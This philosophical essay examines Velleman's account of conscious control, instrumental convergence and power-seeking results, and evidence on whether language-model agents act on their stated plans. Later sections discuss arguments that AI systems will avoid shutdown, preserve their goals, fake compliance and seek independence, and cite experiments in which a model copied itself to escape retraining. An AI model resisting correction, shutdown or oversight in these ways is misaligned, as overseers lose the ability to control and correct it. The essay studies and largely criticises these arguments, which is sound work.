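A good overseer will step in selectively. Suppose that the agent would get 80 out of 100 shipments through on its own, and that she takes over 25, including all 20 that would have failed. If she gets only half of those 25 through, an average of 87.5 out of 100 will arrive. The agent should welcome her, even though her success rate is much lower than its own, because she takes over the cases in which it would have done worst.

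The agent's attitude also depends on what it counts as success. If the overseer stops a shipment because the medicine is contaminated, an agent that cares only about meeting Friday's deadline has failed, but one that cares about the patients has been kept from harming them.

### Agents with random goals

Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out how common such reasons for avoiding interference are. They usually imagine an agent whose goals we know nothing about, and ask what it would probably do.

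In a 2021 paper that Thorstad examines, Alexander Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Roughly, an agent has power in a state if it could do well at many different goals from there.

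Turner and colleagues then ask what happens if we shuffle the rewards among the states. Suppose, for example, that an agent can shut itself down or enter a room that leads to three other places, and cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to rank the four final states. Shutdown comes top in only 6 of them, so in the other 18 the agent does better by entering the room. They prove a much more general result of this kind and conclude that agents will tend to avoid shutdown.

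Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. The count of 18 out of 24 predicts its behaviour only if its designers were about equally likely to produce each ranking. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose to go there, and that we could make them safe by telling them about it. One might reply that a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. That seems right, but it means that the number of states an option leads to is not a good guide to what agents would choose.

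Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a more general model. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other. It could have almost any preferences, but it is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. Whether it chooses the more powerful of two positions depends on what "wider" means:

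| How the more powerful position compares with the other | What the random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and some others | It is more likely to choose the more powerful position, but not certain to |
| It extends the range of lotteries in every direction | It chooses the more powerful position with probability 1 |
| It offers all the same lotteries and some others, but only after we relabel the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position |
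| It extends the range in every direction, but only after we relabel the outcomes | It is more likely to choose the more powerful position, but not certain to |

These results support Omohundro and Bostrom up to a point, but real choices usually involve giving up some possibilities to gain others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power could predict what random agents will choose. This is because the kind of control an agent wants depends on how easy it is to please. Suppose an agent could spend a week at the beach, in the mountains or in a city. With a *veto*, it can rule out one of these outcomes, and a fair coin decides between the other two. With a *boost*, it can name a favourite, which then has a probability of 3/5, while the others have 1/5 each. An agent that would be happy anywhere except the city is certain to be happy with the veto, but has only a 4/5 chance with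 the boost. An agent that would be happy only at the beach has a 1/2 chance with the veto and a 3/5 chance with the boost.

Tarsney thinks the argument for power-seeking is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. He thinks it is much less predictive in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life. Power in his sense also doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever any of the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings.

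### Survival and later choices

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are set by chance. In a one-off choice between two options, he finds that she is equally likely to prefer either. In other decisions, he finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, that lead to more choices later and, in many cases, that preserve her present desires. He finds no general tendency to survive or to acquire resources.

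Wanting more choices later differs from wanting to survive, and can lead an agent to risk death. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, her bias towards later choices makes her more likely to play.

Tarsney, by contrast, thinks his results somewhat support the idea that agents will try to survive. An agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened if it had died, simply by doing nothing. Survival therefore doesn't narrow the range of lotteries it can choose from, and normally widens it. He admits that this is somewhat idealised. Gallow allows Sia to care about how an outcome comes about, so for her, dying and surviving but doing nothing are different outcomes, and she might prefer either.

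Gallow's assumption is more realistic, since people often care about what they do as well as what results from it. But we can't learn much about survival or resources from his even odds for one-off choices, because the point of surviving or having resources is to be in a better position later.

### Keeping one's goals

Gallow agrees with Bostrom most closely about goals. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will lead her to choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If the strength of her desire for each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite. She keeps her desires in two of the three, so the chance that she keeps them is 2/3.

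Even this tendency can reverse. Suppose Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right button, and pressing that makes her want to press the left one again. If she insisted on keeping her present goal, she could never press the left button.

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, make a more radical objection. They accept that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it, but deny that giving the goal up is irrational. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. She never failed to pursue a goal she had, because she painted while she had the goal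 and stopped only after losing it.

One critic replied that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that she wouldn't get one without pressing it. This seems right if she wanted the wall to be blue regardless of what she might want later. If she wanted only to satisfy whichever goals she had at the time, she would have no reason to mind losing the goal. But someone who cared only about that would have a reason to adopt goals that were very easy to satisfy. So the usual argument for goal preservation assumes that agents judge the future by their present goals.

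### Telling the two desires apart

An instrumental desire for control depends on an agent's other goals and circumstances, so it can disappear or turn into a desire to hand control to someone else. A constitutive desire for control would be present whatever else the agent wanted. It need not be strong, and other motives could outweigh it, so a single decision might not reveal it.

Some observations would help to distinguish them:

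- *Control without a use.* Someone who forgets why she is out walking, when nothing depends on it, has no instrumental reason to stop and remember. If she stops anyway, she seems to want to know what she is doing for some other reason.
- *Goals that control would hinder.* A pianist may play better if she lets her fingers take over. If she wanted control only as a means, she should stop wanting it as soon as she realised this. Velleman would expect her inclination towards control to remain even while she tried to relax it.
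- *The same result without the control.* If the surgeon is reluctant to let a better machine do the stitching, she doesn't want control only for her patient's sake.
- *Losing the desire.* If we could remove an agent's inclination towards conscious control and leave the rest of its psychology alone, we could see whether it still chose between alternatives, kept to its plans and responded to reasons.

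Only the last of these bears directly on whether the desire is constitutive. An agent might want control in every situation, for its own sake, and still be able to act without wanting it. The desire would then meet only part (i) of Katsafanas's definition. Even if removing the desire left the agent unable to act, that would show only that agents of its kind need it.

Resistance to interference is not enough to show that an agent desires conscious control. The customs agent resists the careless overseer because it wants to deliver medicine, and we don't need to suppose that it wants anything else. An agent that broke out of a test might only want to find out how the testers were scoring it. Nor would a lack of resistance show that an agent had no desire for conscious control, since it might knowingly direct everything it did and still welcome supervision. Whether wanting conscious control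 leads to wanting independence is a separate question.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom combined his claim about convergent means with the orthogonality thesis, according to which more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill in finding means to ends. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could want only to make paperclips. If every agent had to desire control over its own conduct, that desire would seem to be an exception to the thesis.

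Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a version of the thesis but says that "taken literally", it is false. An agent that wanted above all to be much less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal took twenty years to consult could hardly function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. For other goals, he thinks the thesis is very hard to deny, because one would have to say, for example, that a society with huge resources and a million years to spend could not build an efficient agent with a certain goal, however much it wanted to.

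A constitutive desire for conscious control wouldn't require anyone to say that. One could build a machine that wanted to make paperclips, or to count grains of sand, as long as it also wanted to be in conscious control while doing so. The desire would rule out only goals that no agent could combine with it. One couldn't build an agent that wanted paperclips *and nothing else*, but even that may not be an exception to the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about final goals and Velleman denied that the aim of control is one of an agent's ends. In his 1996 account, the aim also adds the same weight to whichever option the agent accepts, so we could infer very little from it about whether a machine would choose paperclips or people.

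Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for skill in finding means but doubt that it holds for general intelligence. They think that because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, an intellect far better than ours should be able to do so too. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that being able to revise a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to do so. For example, a machine that wanted only paperclips might write excellent papers on ethics without wanting to act on them.

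Dung also considers the view that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without having some motive to do it. He argues that, if this is true, a machine that said "killing is wrong" and killed people without hesitation wouldn't be making a genuine moral judgement, but it doesn't follow that an intelligent machine would behave well. Similarly, saying that Petra only behaves would change how we describe her, not what she does.

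Dung thinks that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that an agent needs a specific final goal to have, or to learn, certain abilities. As Petra's case showed, a constitutive desire has to pass much the same test, whether or not it counts as a final goal.

Dung offers some evidence that abilities don't depend on particular goals. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize whatever its designers reward, and it can become very good at this even when the reward is silly. Some systems that played video games learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. But he leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the ability to do a wide range of complex tasks in the real world, and whether his argument extends to systems that learn in other ways.

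Perhaps a system could learn to carry out long plans only if it also learned to keep track of what it was doing. That would show that the system needs an *ability*. It would be evidence that the system also needs a desire only if it couldn't use this ability without an inclination to know what it was doing, in addition to wanting its plans to succeed.

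## 2024 to 2026: whether AI systems act in Velleman's sense

The robot in Velleman's 1996 footnote controls whether its hand moves, but not whether it moves its hand out of a desire to save a glass. Velleman mentioned it only as a contrast. Language-model agents are more serious candidates for full-blooded action. In these programs, a language model, which is a system trained to continue text, writes down what it is going to do and then calls tools such as a search function or a booking form. The plan often includes reasons, so the program at least produces sentences of the kind that Velleman thinks an agent accepts.

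### Four questions about a hotel booking

Suppose a customer asks such an agent for a refundable room in Lisbon. The agent writes, "I'll read the Hotel Alfa's cancellation terms, because the customer needs a refundable room." It then reads the terms and books the room. To find out whether it acts in Velleman's 1996 sense, one would have to ask:

1. Does it represent what it is about to do, and why?
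2. Does that representation cause the behaviour?
3. Does it hold back until it has formed the representation?
4. Does it have anything like an inclination to keep what it does in line with what it has accepted it will do?

The written sentence is some evidence that the agent represents what it is about to do, but weaker evidence that it represents why. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents customer-service tasks in which either of two records was useful to read first. Without a plan to follow, the agents tended to start at the top of the list. When the researchers reversed the list, the agents became 63 to 98 percentage points less likely to choose the record that had been at the top. If the hotel agent chose the Alfa because it came first on a list, its sentence about the customer's needs would not explain that choice. The agent would be like Ruth, who thinks she is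 missing the party because she needs an early night.

Identifying the motive would require varying the customer's needs and the order of the list separately to see which the agent's choice depended on. If the agent's sentence had no influence over that dependence, the agent might still control whether it read the terms, but not whether it read them for the customer's sake. Velleman's robot lacks this second kind of control.

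An agent might also represent its next step without writing it down. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two models that write out their reasoning before they respond. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored over 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

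But an observer can sometimes predict an action from a state that doesn't represent it. A nurse may predict from a man's blood pressure that he is about to faint, though his blood pressure isn't a thought about fainting. Better evidence that the state represents the action would be that the system uses it as information about itself, for example to answer correctly when interrupted and asked what it was going to do next.

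In his 2004 replies, Velleman says that an agent aims first to know what he is doing at the time, and does this mainly by anticipating what he is about to do. So an agent doesn't need to foresee the whole booking, and could lose track of a long plan while still meeting the first condition at each step.

### Whether the plan does any work

The agent's sentence may match its next call without causing it. An earlier state might have produced both, just as a fall in air pressure lowers the barometer reading and brings rain.

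Deleting a model's plan to see whether its behavior changes can understate the plan's influence. In one set of retail tasks, Li and colleagues found that a model read record A first in 90.89% of runs when its plan put A first, in 84.90% when it had no plan, and in only 0.26% when the plan put record B first. Reversing the plan's priority therefore changed the rate by 90.63 percentage points, compared with 5.99 for deleting the plan. Similarly, a woman who always has coffee at eleven would have it even if she lost her diary, but she might have tea if she found "tea" written there.

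These plans came from outside, through the channel developers use to instruct the model, so the model's ability to follow them doesn't show that it can be guided by a plan of its own. In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), the agent writes its own plan and carries on. The experimenters then replay the same steps without the plan and compare the model's internal states in both runs. They discard whatever the model produces during the replay, so the comparison doesn't reveal what it would have done without its plan. The replayed steps also include the agent's later remarks, which may repeat parts of the plan.

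Altering the agent's own sentence would be more informative. If an experimenter secretly changed "Alfa" to "Beta" and the agent then read the Beta's terms, the sentence would have directed the call. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes interventions with a similar logic, each chosen so that the model should switch to one particular answer if the reasoning matters. Such a switch is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, which almost any damage to the model could cause.

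In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning involves the same internal concepts as its direct answer. They also suppressed the shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They found that the overlap did not reliably indicate whether those concepts drove the answer.

The influence of written reasoning seems to vary a great deal. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 models in which reasoning was faithful in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, and training methods mattered more than size. It also cites experiments in which models mentioned their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the role of the reasoning also depends on the task's difficulty. Similarly, a person who writes out her working for 7 × 8 probably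 knows the answer already, but she may need to write it out for 4,738 × 296.

Most of this work concerns answers to questions, but Esakkiraja and colleagues tested tool calls. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states when it was about to call a tool and when it was not. They then added this difference to the model's states, or subtracted it, to push the model towards or away from a call. The strongest push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A push based on an unrelated distinction reversed none.

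In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. The model explains that it can't play songs when there is no push, but with the push its reasoning ends in a decision to set the volume to 100. The researchers found that a model's reasoning often justified its new decision instead of resisting it.

This looks like when you caught the glass by reflex, and your hand moved before you became aware of moving it. But the early internal state might be the system's acceptance that it will call the tool. Velleman doesn't require an agent to put its acceptance into words or to deliberate first. A man who decides at once to take an umbrella, and then thinks up reasons, still acts on his decision. If the early state is like his decision, the experiment shows a representation causing behaviour, even if the later reasoning has no effect on that behaviour.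 There is still doubt about whether the state represents anything.

Written reasoning may also help to carry a decision through. One of the models could work with or without it, and in one test the push towards a tool call succeeded in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. But the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote, so a model that wrote more also received more pushes.

*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a system that seems to decide late in its reasoning, unlike the models found to decide before they reason. The system reasons before choosing whether to intervene. For most of that time, a probe of its internal states predicts the choice little better than the text alone would. At the end, the probe's score rises sharply to 0.976. When the system doesn't reason first, a probe already scores 0.997 before the system has written anything.

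### Waiting, and keeping to the plan

Even if the hotel agent's sentence causes its call, the agent may not have held back until it had written the sentence. The surrounding software may have prompted the agent for a plan first. Similarly, a bus may leave at nine with all its passengers seated even though the driver didn't wait for them.

*PRIOR* (2026) compares models first trained on three sets of examples, which differed in how many tool calls they contained. After reinforcement learning, two of the models reasoned for longer before each call in the runs where they still used tools, probably because the extra reasoning helped them solve the problem. If so, the longer reasoning is instrumental and is not evidence for or against an inclination to know what they are doing.

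A better test would be a version of your walk up Fifth Avenue. Suppose the record of the booking grows too long and the software cuts the beginning. The agent is now looking at the opening hours of a hotel swimming pool, and nothing left in the record explains why. If it stopped to work out what it was doing, even after learning that nothing depended on the answer, it would be behaving as Velleman thinks you would. If it went on to the next page, it would be more like Ben.

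Researchers also check whether agents keep to their plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares the steps agents announce with the actions they take, and counts a plan's structure as preserved only if every checkable step occurs in order. *From Plan to Action* (2026) tests programming agents under eight conditions, including removing the plan, leaving out a step, changing the order and repeating the plan as a reminder.

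These comparisons measure how well plans and actions match, but a match could have several causes. The plan may describe the obvious way to do the job, which the agent would have followed anyway, or the agent may keep to the plan because doing so helps it finish. An agent with the inclination Velleman describes would tend to do what it has accepted it will do, even when neither explanation applied.

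Li and colleagues' tasks could be adapted to test this, because the agent can read the two records in either order. Suppose the agent announces that it will read A first, and an experimenter changes the announcement to B and adds that the order doesn't matter. If the agent then reads B first, it has some tendency to make its behaviour fit the announcement. If it reads A and then corrects the announcement, it is changing the announcement to fit its behaviour, as you do after a reflexive catch.

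Even the first result would be hard to interpret. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people say they will do something and then do it, so the agent might read B only because such text usually continues that way.

### Language models as self-predictors

A forum essay, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, argues that prediction of this kind could be the basis of a model's agency. It defines an action, roughly, as a belief that is more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action if I grab the glass whenever I believe it. A goal is a belief that the predictor thinks probable and whose truth depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal. "The sun will rise" isn't, because it doesn't depend on anything I do, and "I will freeze" isn't, because I don't expect it to happen.

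The belief "I will be hydrated" also tends to make itself true, but being hydrated isn't an action. The essay therefore counts as actions only the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs through which the predictor's other beliefs influence its movements. Drinking water is then an action, and being hydrated is a consequence of it.

This is very close to Velleman's directive knowledge, except that Velleman says what you accept comes true because you are inclined to do what you have accepted. The essay leaves that connection to an unspecified "actuator", which for a language model could be entirely outside the model.

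In its initial training, a model predicts the next word of a text that already exists, so its predictions have to fit the text. When people use the model, software adds the predicted word to the text or carries out the tool call that the words describe. The text now fits the prediction, though nothing in the model needs to have changed. Similarly, if someone connected a weather forecaster's bulletins to a machine that controlled the weather, her forecasts would cause the weather they predicted, but that would not give her any inclination to make them true. Later training, in which engineers reward a model for completing tasks, might give it such an inclination, but that would need separate evidence.

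The essay's definition also seems to include accidents, such as when a climber believes he will let go and is so horrified by this belief that he does. Velleman has trouble excluding this case too, but he can at least ask whether the inclination towards control played its proper part.

Another difference is that Velleman's inclination towards control works on other motives, such as your desire to save the glass, whereas a language model, according to the essay, has no reward or utility function and "it's just prediction all the way down". Its behaviour then depends on which continuation is most coherent. This is more like Velleman's later view, on which agents do what makes sense. But his agents want to make sense of *themselves*, whereas a language model can continue a story as any character who fits it.

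The essay's main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that often recognised test scenarios as artificial and behaved unethically in about a quarter of those cases. The proposed explanation is that bad behaviour fitted the scenario. That may be right, but a system with quite stable goals might also behave badly if it thought it was in a game where nobody would get hurt.

The essay admits that its definition leaves out long-term goals that seem unlikely at first. A girl who dreams of an Olympic medal may not expect to win one, so winning doesn't yet count as her goal. The essay suggests that she has a bias towards believing she will win, strong enough that her beliefs about diet and training adjust to fit it. But this bias looks very much like a desire. Velleman avoids the problem by distinguishing wanting a medal from accepting that one will win it.

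### What other accounts require

Other recent accounts of artificial agency use different criteria. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even the basic agency of a bacterium. A bacterium adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive, while an AI system, they argue, pursues objectives that its designers have set. But a bacterium presumably has no idea what it is doing, so a system could pass this test without meeting any of Velleman's conditions. It could also meet his conditions and fail the test.

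It is also unclear why the origin of an objective should matter so much, since the bacterium didn't choose survival as its goal either. Enactivists, who base agency on the way living things maintain themselves, offer one answer. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Barandiaran and Almendros deny agency to language models for this kind of reason. They require, among other things, that a system's standards come from the conditions of its own existence. A bacterium dies if it fails to find food, but booking the wrong room doesn't threaten the hotel agent's existence.

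Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, cites Velleman but writes about moral responsibility, which he thinks requires a being whose thoughts have meaning for the being itself and who can take its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading means something only to the people who use it, whereas a woman who makes a promise understands that she has committed herself and can later recognise that she has broken the promise.

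Keshet argues that language models, including those that write out their reasoning, have neither feature. They generate each word by sampling from a probability distribution learned from text, and he thinks that picking at random isn't choosing. He is right about randomness, but always taking the most probable word would remove it without settling whether the system chooses. The harder question is whether one process could be both a statistical selection and a weighing of reasons. A description of a woman's neurons wouldn't mention her reasons either, but she may still have some. Keshet rejects such functionalist replies. Velleman can't dismiss them so quickly, because he also hopes to explain an agent's part in action by how its mind works.

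In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system has goals in the minimal sense if attributing goals to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. The hotel agent would probably do well on goal-directedness, and fairly well on efficacy because it can make the booking itself. It would do less well on autonomy because it waits for a customer to start it.

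Intentionality, which Dung understands as acting for reasons, is the dimension closest to Velleman's concerns. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are other ways of acting for reasons. A system might be able to reflect on its reasons in this way without any standing desire to do so.

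In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They think a "smart" robot vacuum cleaner has enough of these to have some claim to be an agent. Self-monitoring resembles keeping track of what one is doing. But they define autonomy as exercising the other six capacities more or less without external control, which is independence, not autonomy in Velleman's sense.

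Fourie asks what kind of agent an AI system might be. He classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. A company, for example, is a collective, legal, non-human agent. He considers whether an AI system might be an individual, legal, non-human agent, which he calls controversial. Legal agency is the ability to change rights and duties by what one does, even unintentionally. If the law allowed, the hotel agent could therefore have legal agency without meeting any of Velleman's conditions.

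None of these accounts makes a desire about one's own conduct a condition of agency itself. Formosa and colleagues come closest when they discuss the fuller autonomy of some mature human beings. They mention Frankfurt's view that this autonomy requires second-order desires, but only as one theory among others. Velleman could reply that the other accounts describe something less than full-blooded action. But several of them discuss planning, self-monitoring or acting for reasons, and he would have to show that a system couldn't fully have these abilities without a desire about its own conduct.

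### What a designer could build

Whether an AI system could have Velleman's aim depends partly on what the aim is. In 1996 he described it by its function and allowed that it might belong to a mechanism. If having the aim requires only performing that function, an engineer could build a system that has it.

*CASE* (2026) describes a method that might help with part of the job. It represents a model's work as a chain, Z → X → Y, from instruction to reasoning to answer. Models can also take a shortcut from Z straight to Y. The method uses training and runtime constraints to strengthen the path from X to Y and weaken the shortcut. In the hotel agent, Z would be the customer's request, X the sentence about what the agent is going to do, and Y the tool call.

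Strengthening the path from X to Y would give the sentence more influence over the call, but the agent might still make calls without first writing such a sentence. The engineer could therefore add a component that served the same function as Velleman's inclination, making each call less likely until the agent had accepted that it would make that call, and more likely afterwards.

Many people might object that this is too easy, because the inclination ought to be the agent's own, and the component is like a clerk who checks forms. Velleman's 2004 revision supports this objection, since he there attributes the aim to the agent and not to a sub-personal system. But an engineer might train the same tendency into the whole model. If the aim is only a matter of function, it is hard to see what that model would lack.

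An engineer could also test what an agent loses without the inclination, which would be very hard to do with a person. She could make two copies of the hotel agent and give the inclination to only one. If the copy without it managed just as well, it would be like Petra, and Velleman would have to explain why only the other copy was acting.

Velleman calls the control that agents want "conscious", but he explains this as knowledge that guides behaviour and says nothing about how it feels. Dung assumes that acting for reasons doesn't require felt experience, though he admits that this is controversial. Some people will say that wanting control has to involve feeling something.

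Philosophers disagree similarly about desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the view that a desire is a set of dispositions. The narrow version includes only dispositions to behave and to have other mental states, while the wide version can also include dispositions to have conscious experiences. The paper argues that almost all the theories of belief and desire it considers suggest that language agents can have both.

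If a desire for control must include felt experience, the engineer's experiment can't show whether either copy has one, because each might behave exactly as it does without feeling anything. Asking them wouldn't help, since a language model can learn from human writing to say that it wants to be in control. Examining their internal workings would help only if the engineer had a theory of which workings produce experience.

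## 2025 to 2026: whether an agent that controls itself must want independence

According to the fourth step of the argument, an agent built with Velleman's aim of conscious control would also want other people not to direct, correct or stop it. Velleman never claimed this, but some writers on AI now argue that artificial agents will want to be free of human control, and that we should gradually give them that freedom. They start from agency or autonomy in general, not from Velleman's aim, so their arguments depend on what they mean by those words.

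### A pilot and a controller

An air traffic controller tells a pilot approaching an airport to descend to 3,000 feet. She reads the instruction back and descends. Pilots read instructions back so that controllers can catch mistakes, but this also fits Velleman's account of conscious control fairly well. The pilot accepts that she is going to descend, and descends because she has accepted it. She consciously controls the descent even though someone else chose it.

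She also follows the instruction willingly, because the controller can see aircraft that she can't. She would be alarmed if he told her to pick any height she liked. She may still be directing herself, since she obeys only because she wants to land safely. But the fourth step says that she must want independence, and she would rather not have it.

In the numerical illustration, her motive for following the instruction has a strength of 5, and her inclination towards control raises the total to 7 once she accepts that she will descend. The total would be the same if she had thought of descending herself, because the inclination doesn't favour an agent's own ideas over other people's.

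An agent can also control itself while acting unwillingly. In Darwall's example, a middle-aged daughter keeps conscious control even when she gives in to her parents and eats her broccoli under protest.

### Taking over and rewriting

The case for the fourth step is stronger if other people can override an agent as well as instruct it. Suppose the pilot is a student, and her instructor has a second set of controls. She accepts that she will turn left and begins to, but he forces the aircraft to the right. What she accepted is now false, and turning right is not her action. If she has an inclination to be in conscious control of her next move, he has frustrated it. So it seems that an agent with this inclination must want others not to override it.

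This argument uses "autonomy" in Velleman's 1996 sense, but it shows something much weaker than a desire for independence. When flight instructors take over, they normally say "I have control", and the student answers "You have control" and lets go. Letting go is then her next move, and she makes it knowingly. She has no further move to control until the instructor hands the aircraft back, but Velleman's inclination isn't a wish to have as many moves as possible. The inclination gives her a reason to want a warning before he takes over, but not to want him out of the aircraft.

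Secret interference is a more serious threat to conscious control. Suppose the instructor could alter the student's motives so that she turned right and then made up a reason. This would resemble the experiments in which researchers pushed a model towards a tool call and the model justified the result in its written reasoning. The student would be wrong about why she was turning, even if she never found out. An agent that wanted conscious control would have a reason to object to this, but not to an open order.

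Another argument for the fourth step concerns an agent's goals. Suppose a sect drugs a woman so that she stops caring about her family and longs to serve its leader. She still has conscious control when she scrubs his floors, because she knows what she is doing and does it because she has decided to, but the values that guide her are no longer her own. This argument uses "autonomy" to mean self-government. If every agent had to want self-government, every agent would have to want protection from people who rewrite its goals.

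Bratman thinks agents need not have self-government as an end, and people who do have that end may still want others to correct them. A nun who takes a vow of obedience after years of thought is following her deepest convictions when she lets the abbess decide where she will work. She may even hope that convent life will change what she wants, and would object only to changes that her own principles condemn.

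In every row of this table the agent lacks independence, but it doesn't always lose anything else.

| What someone else does | Does the agent keep conscious control? | Does it keep self-government? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an order that the agent willingly follows | Yes | Yes, if its own principles support obeying |
| Threatens the agent until it obeys | Yes | Doubtful |
| Takes over after a warning | Yes, until it lets go | Yes, if it agrees to let go |
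| Takes over without a warning | No | Not during the interruption, though its values survive |
| Secretly alters its motive for one act | No | No, as regards that act |
| Replaces its values for good | Yes, if it knows its new motives | No, unless its old values supported the change |

### From having a concept to caring about it

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, asks you to imagine waking up with great intellectual powers and learning that your designers will destroy you unless you adopt their values. Her own reaction would be mistrust, and she asks whether we should expect artificial agents to react differently. Her argument runs roughly like this:

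1. A digital agent tries to preserve itself, starts actions without prompting, keeps its beliefs and intentions over time, responds to reasons, and has a stable core of values and dispositions.
2. Current systems partly meet these conditions, and more advanced ones will meet them fully.
3. Such agents will have learned human concepts, including autonomy and freedom from coercion, and will be able to apply them to themselves.
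4. So they will value their own autonomy and freedom from coercion.
5. If people control them by threatening to delete or modify them, they will pretend to comply while looking for a way out.
6. So people should offer them a contract that makes deleting them a crime and gives them ownership of the computing resources they need.

The important inference here is from step 3 to step 4. Sekatskaya asks us to assume that AI systems acquire human values through something like convergent evolution. She adds that they can reason about the relevant concepts and apply them to themselves, and concludes: "This means they value their own autonomy, creativity, and freedom from coercion." If the assumption already includes valuing their own autonomy, step 4 only repeats it. But the conclusion doesn't follow from their having the concepts, since someone can apply a concept to himself without caring about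 it. For example, a man who has studied theology may know exactly which of his acts are sins and not mind committing them.

Sekatskaya herself says that the goals people pursue probably depend on human neurophysiology. If so, a being could have our concept of coercion without disliking coercion.

She also uses more than one sense of autonomy. In her conditions of agency, "autonomous" action is action that a system starts without waiting for a request. In her account of how an agent's character develops, she requires changes to come from the agent's own higher-order goals, which is a form of self-government. She compares outside overrides to hypnosis and concludes that agents should have a right to protection "from any non-consensual external interference", which would be a right to independence. But the comparison supports only a right not to have one's reasoning bypassed, and the controller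 doesn't bypass the pilot's reasoning when he tells her to descend.

An agent who takes orders can also respond to reasons in the way Sekatskaya requires. In at least one situation, the agent must be disposed to recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. The pilot meets this condition because she would refuse an order to descend into a mountain.

Sekatskaya cites 2024 experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as evidence that current systems already protect themselves. In one setting, the model tried to copy itself elsewhere in 35–80% of cases when it had information about new training that conflicted with its values, compared with 0.5% without that information. She explains this as the model protecting its goals, which may well be right. But a model whose overriding goal was to follow instructions would have the same kind of reason to resist training that might make it rebellious.

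Her own "Psychopathy Pill" illustrates this. The pill would stop us caring about babies, and she thinks that people who do care would refuse it even for a reward. Likewise, an artificial agent that cared about human beings might choose not to delete its concern for them. The argument is quite persuasive, but it applies to other values too. An agent that wholeheartedly valued human guidance would refuse a pill that made it want independence.

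### Letting the system grow up

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, come closer to the idea of conscious control. They ask when an AI system would become a "subject", which they define as something with agency, self-awareness, an understanding of other minds, continuity over time, the ability to think independently and form its own norms, and a special authority about its own mental states. To explain this authority, they cite Anscombe's knowledge without observation, which Velleman also set out to explain.

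Their case for independence, however, rests largely on a comparison with bringing up children. They recommend "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which developers

- begin with strong guidance,
- gradually hand over decisions, starting in limited areas,
- rely on dialogue and negotiation instead of control, and
- aim at values that the system has made its own, not just at compliance.

For example, developers would consider the system's preferences when training it, and would discuss a shutdown with it instead of announcing one. Mossakowski and Grass admit that this involves considerable risks, but they think trying to keep control forever is riskier, because control would have to succeed every time and the attempt might provoke the rebellion it was meant to prevent.

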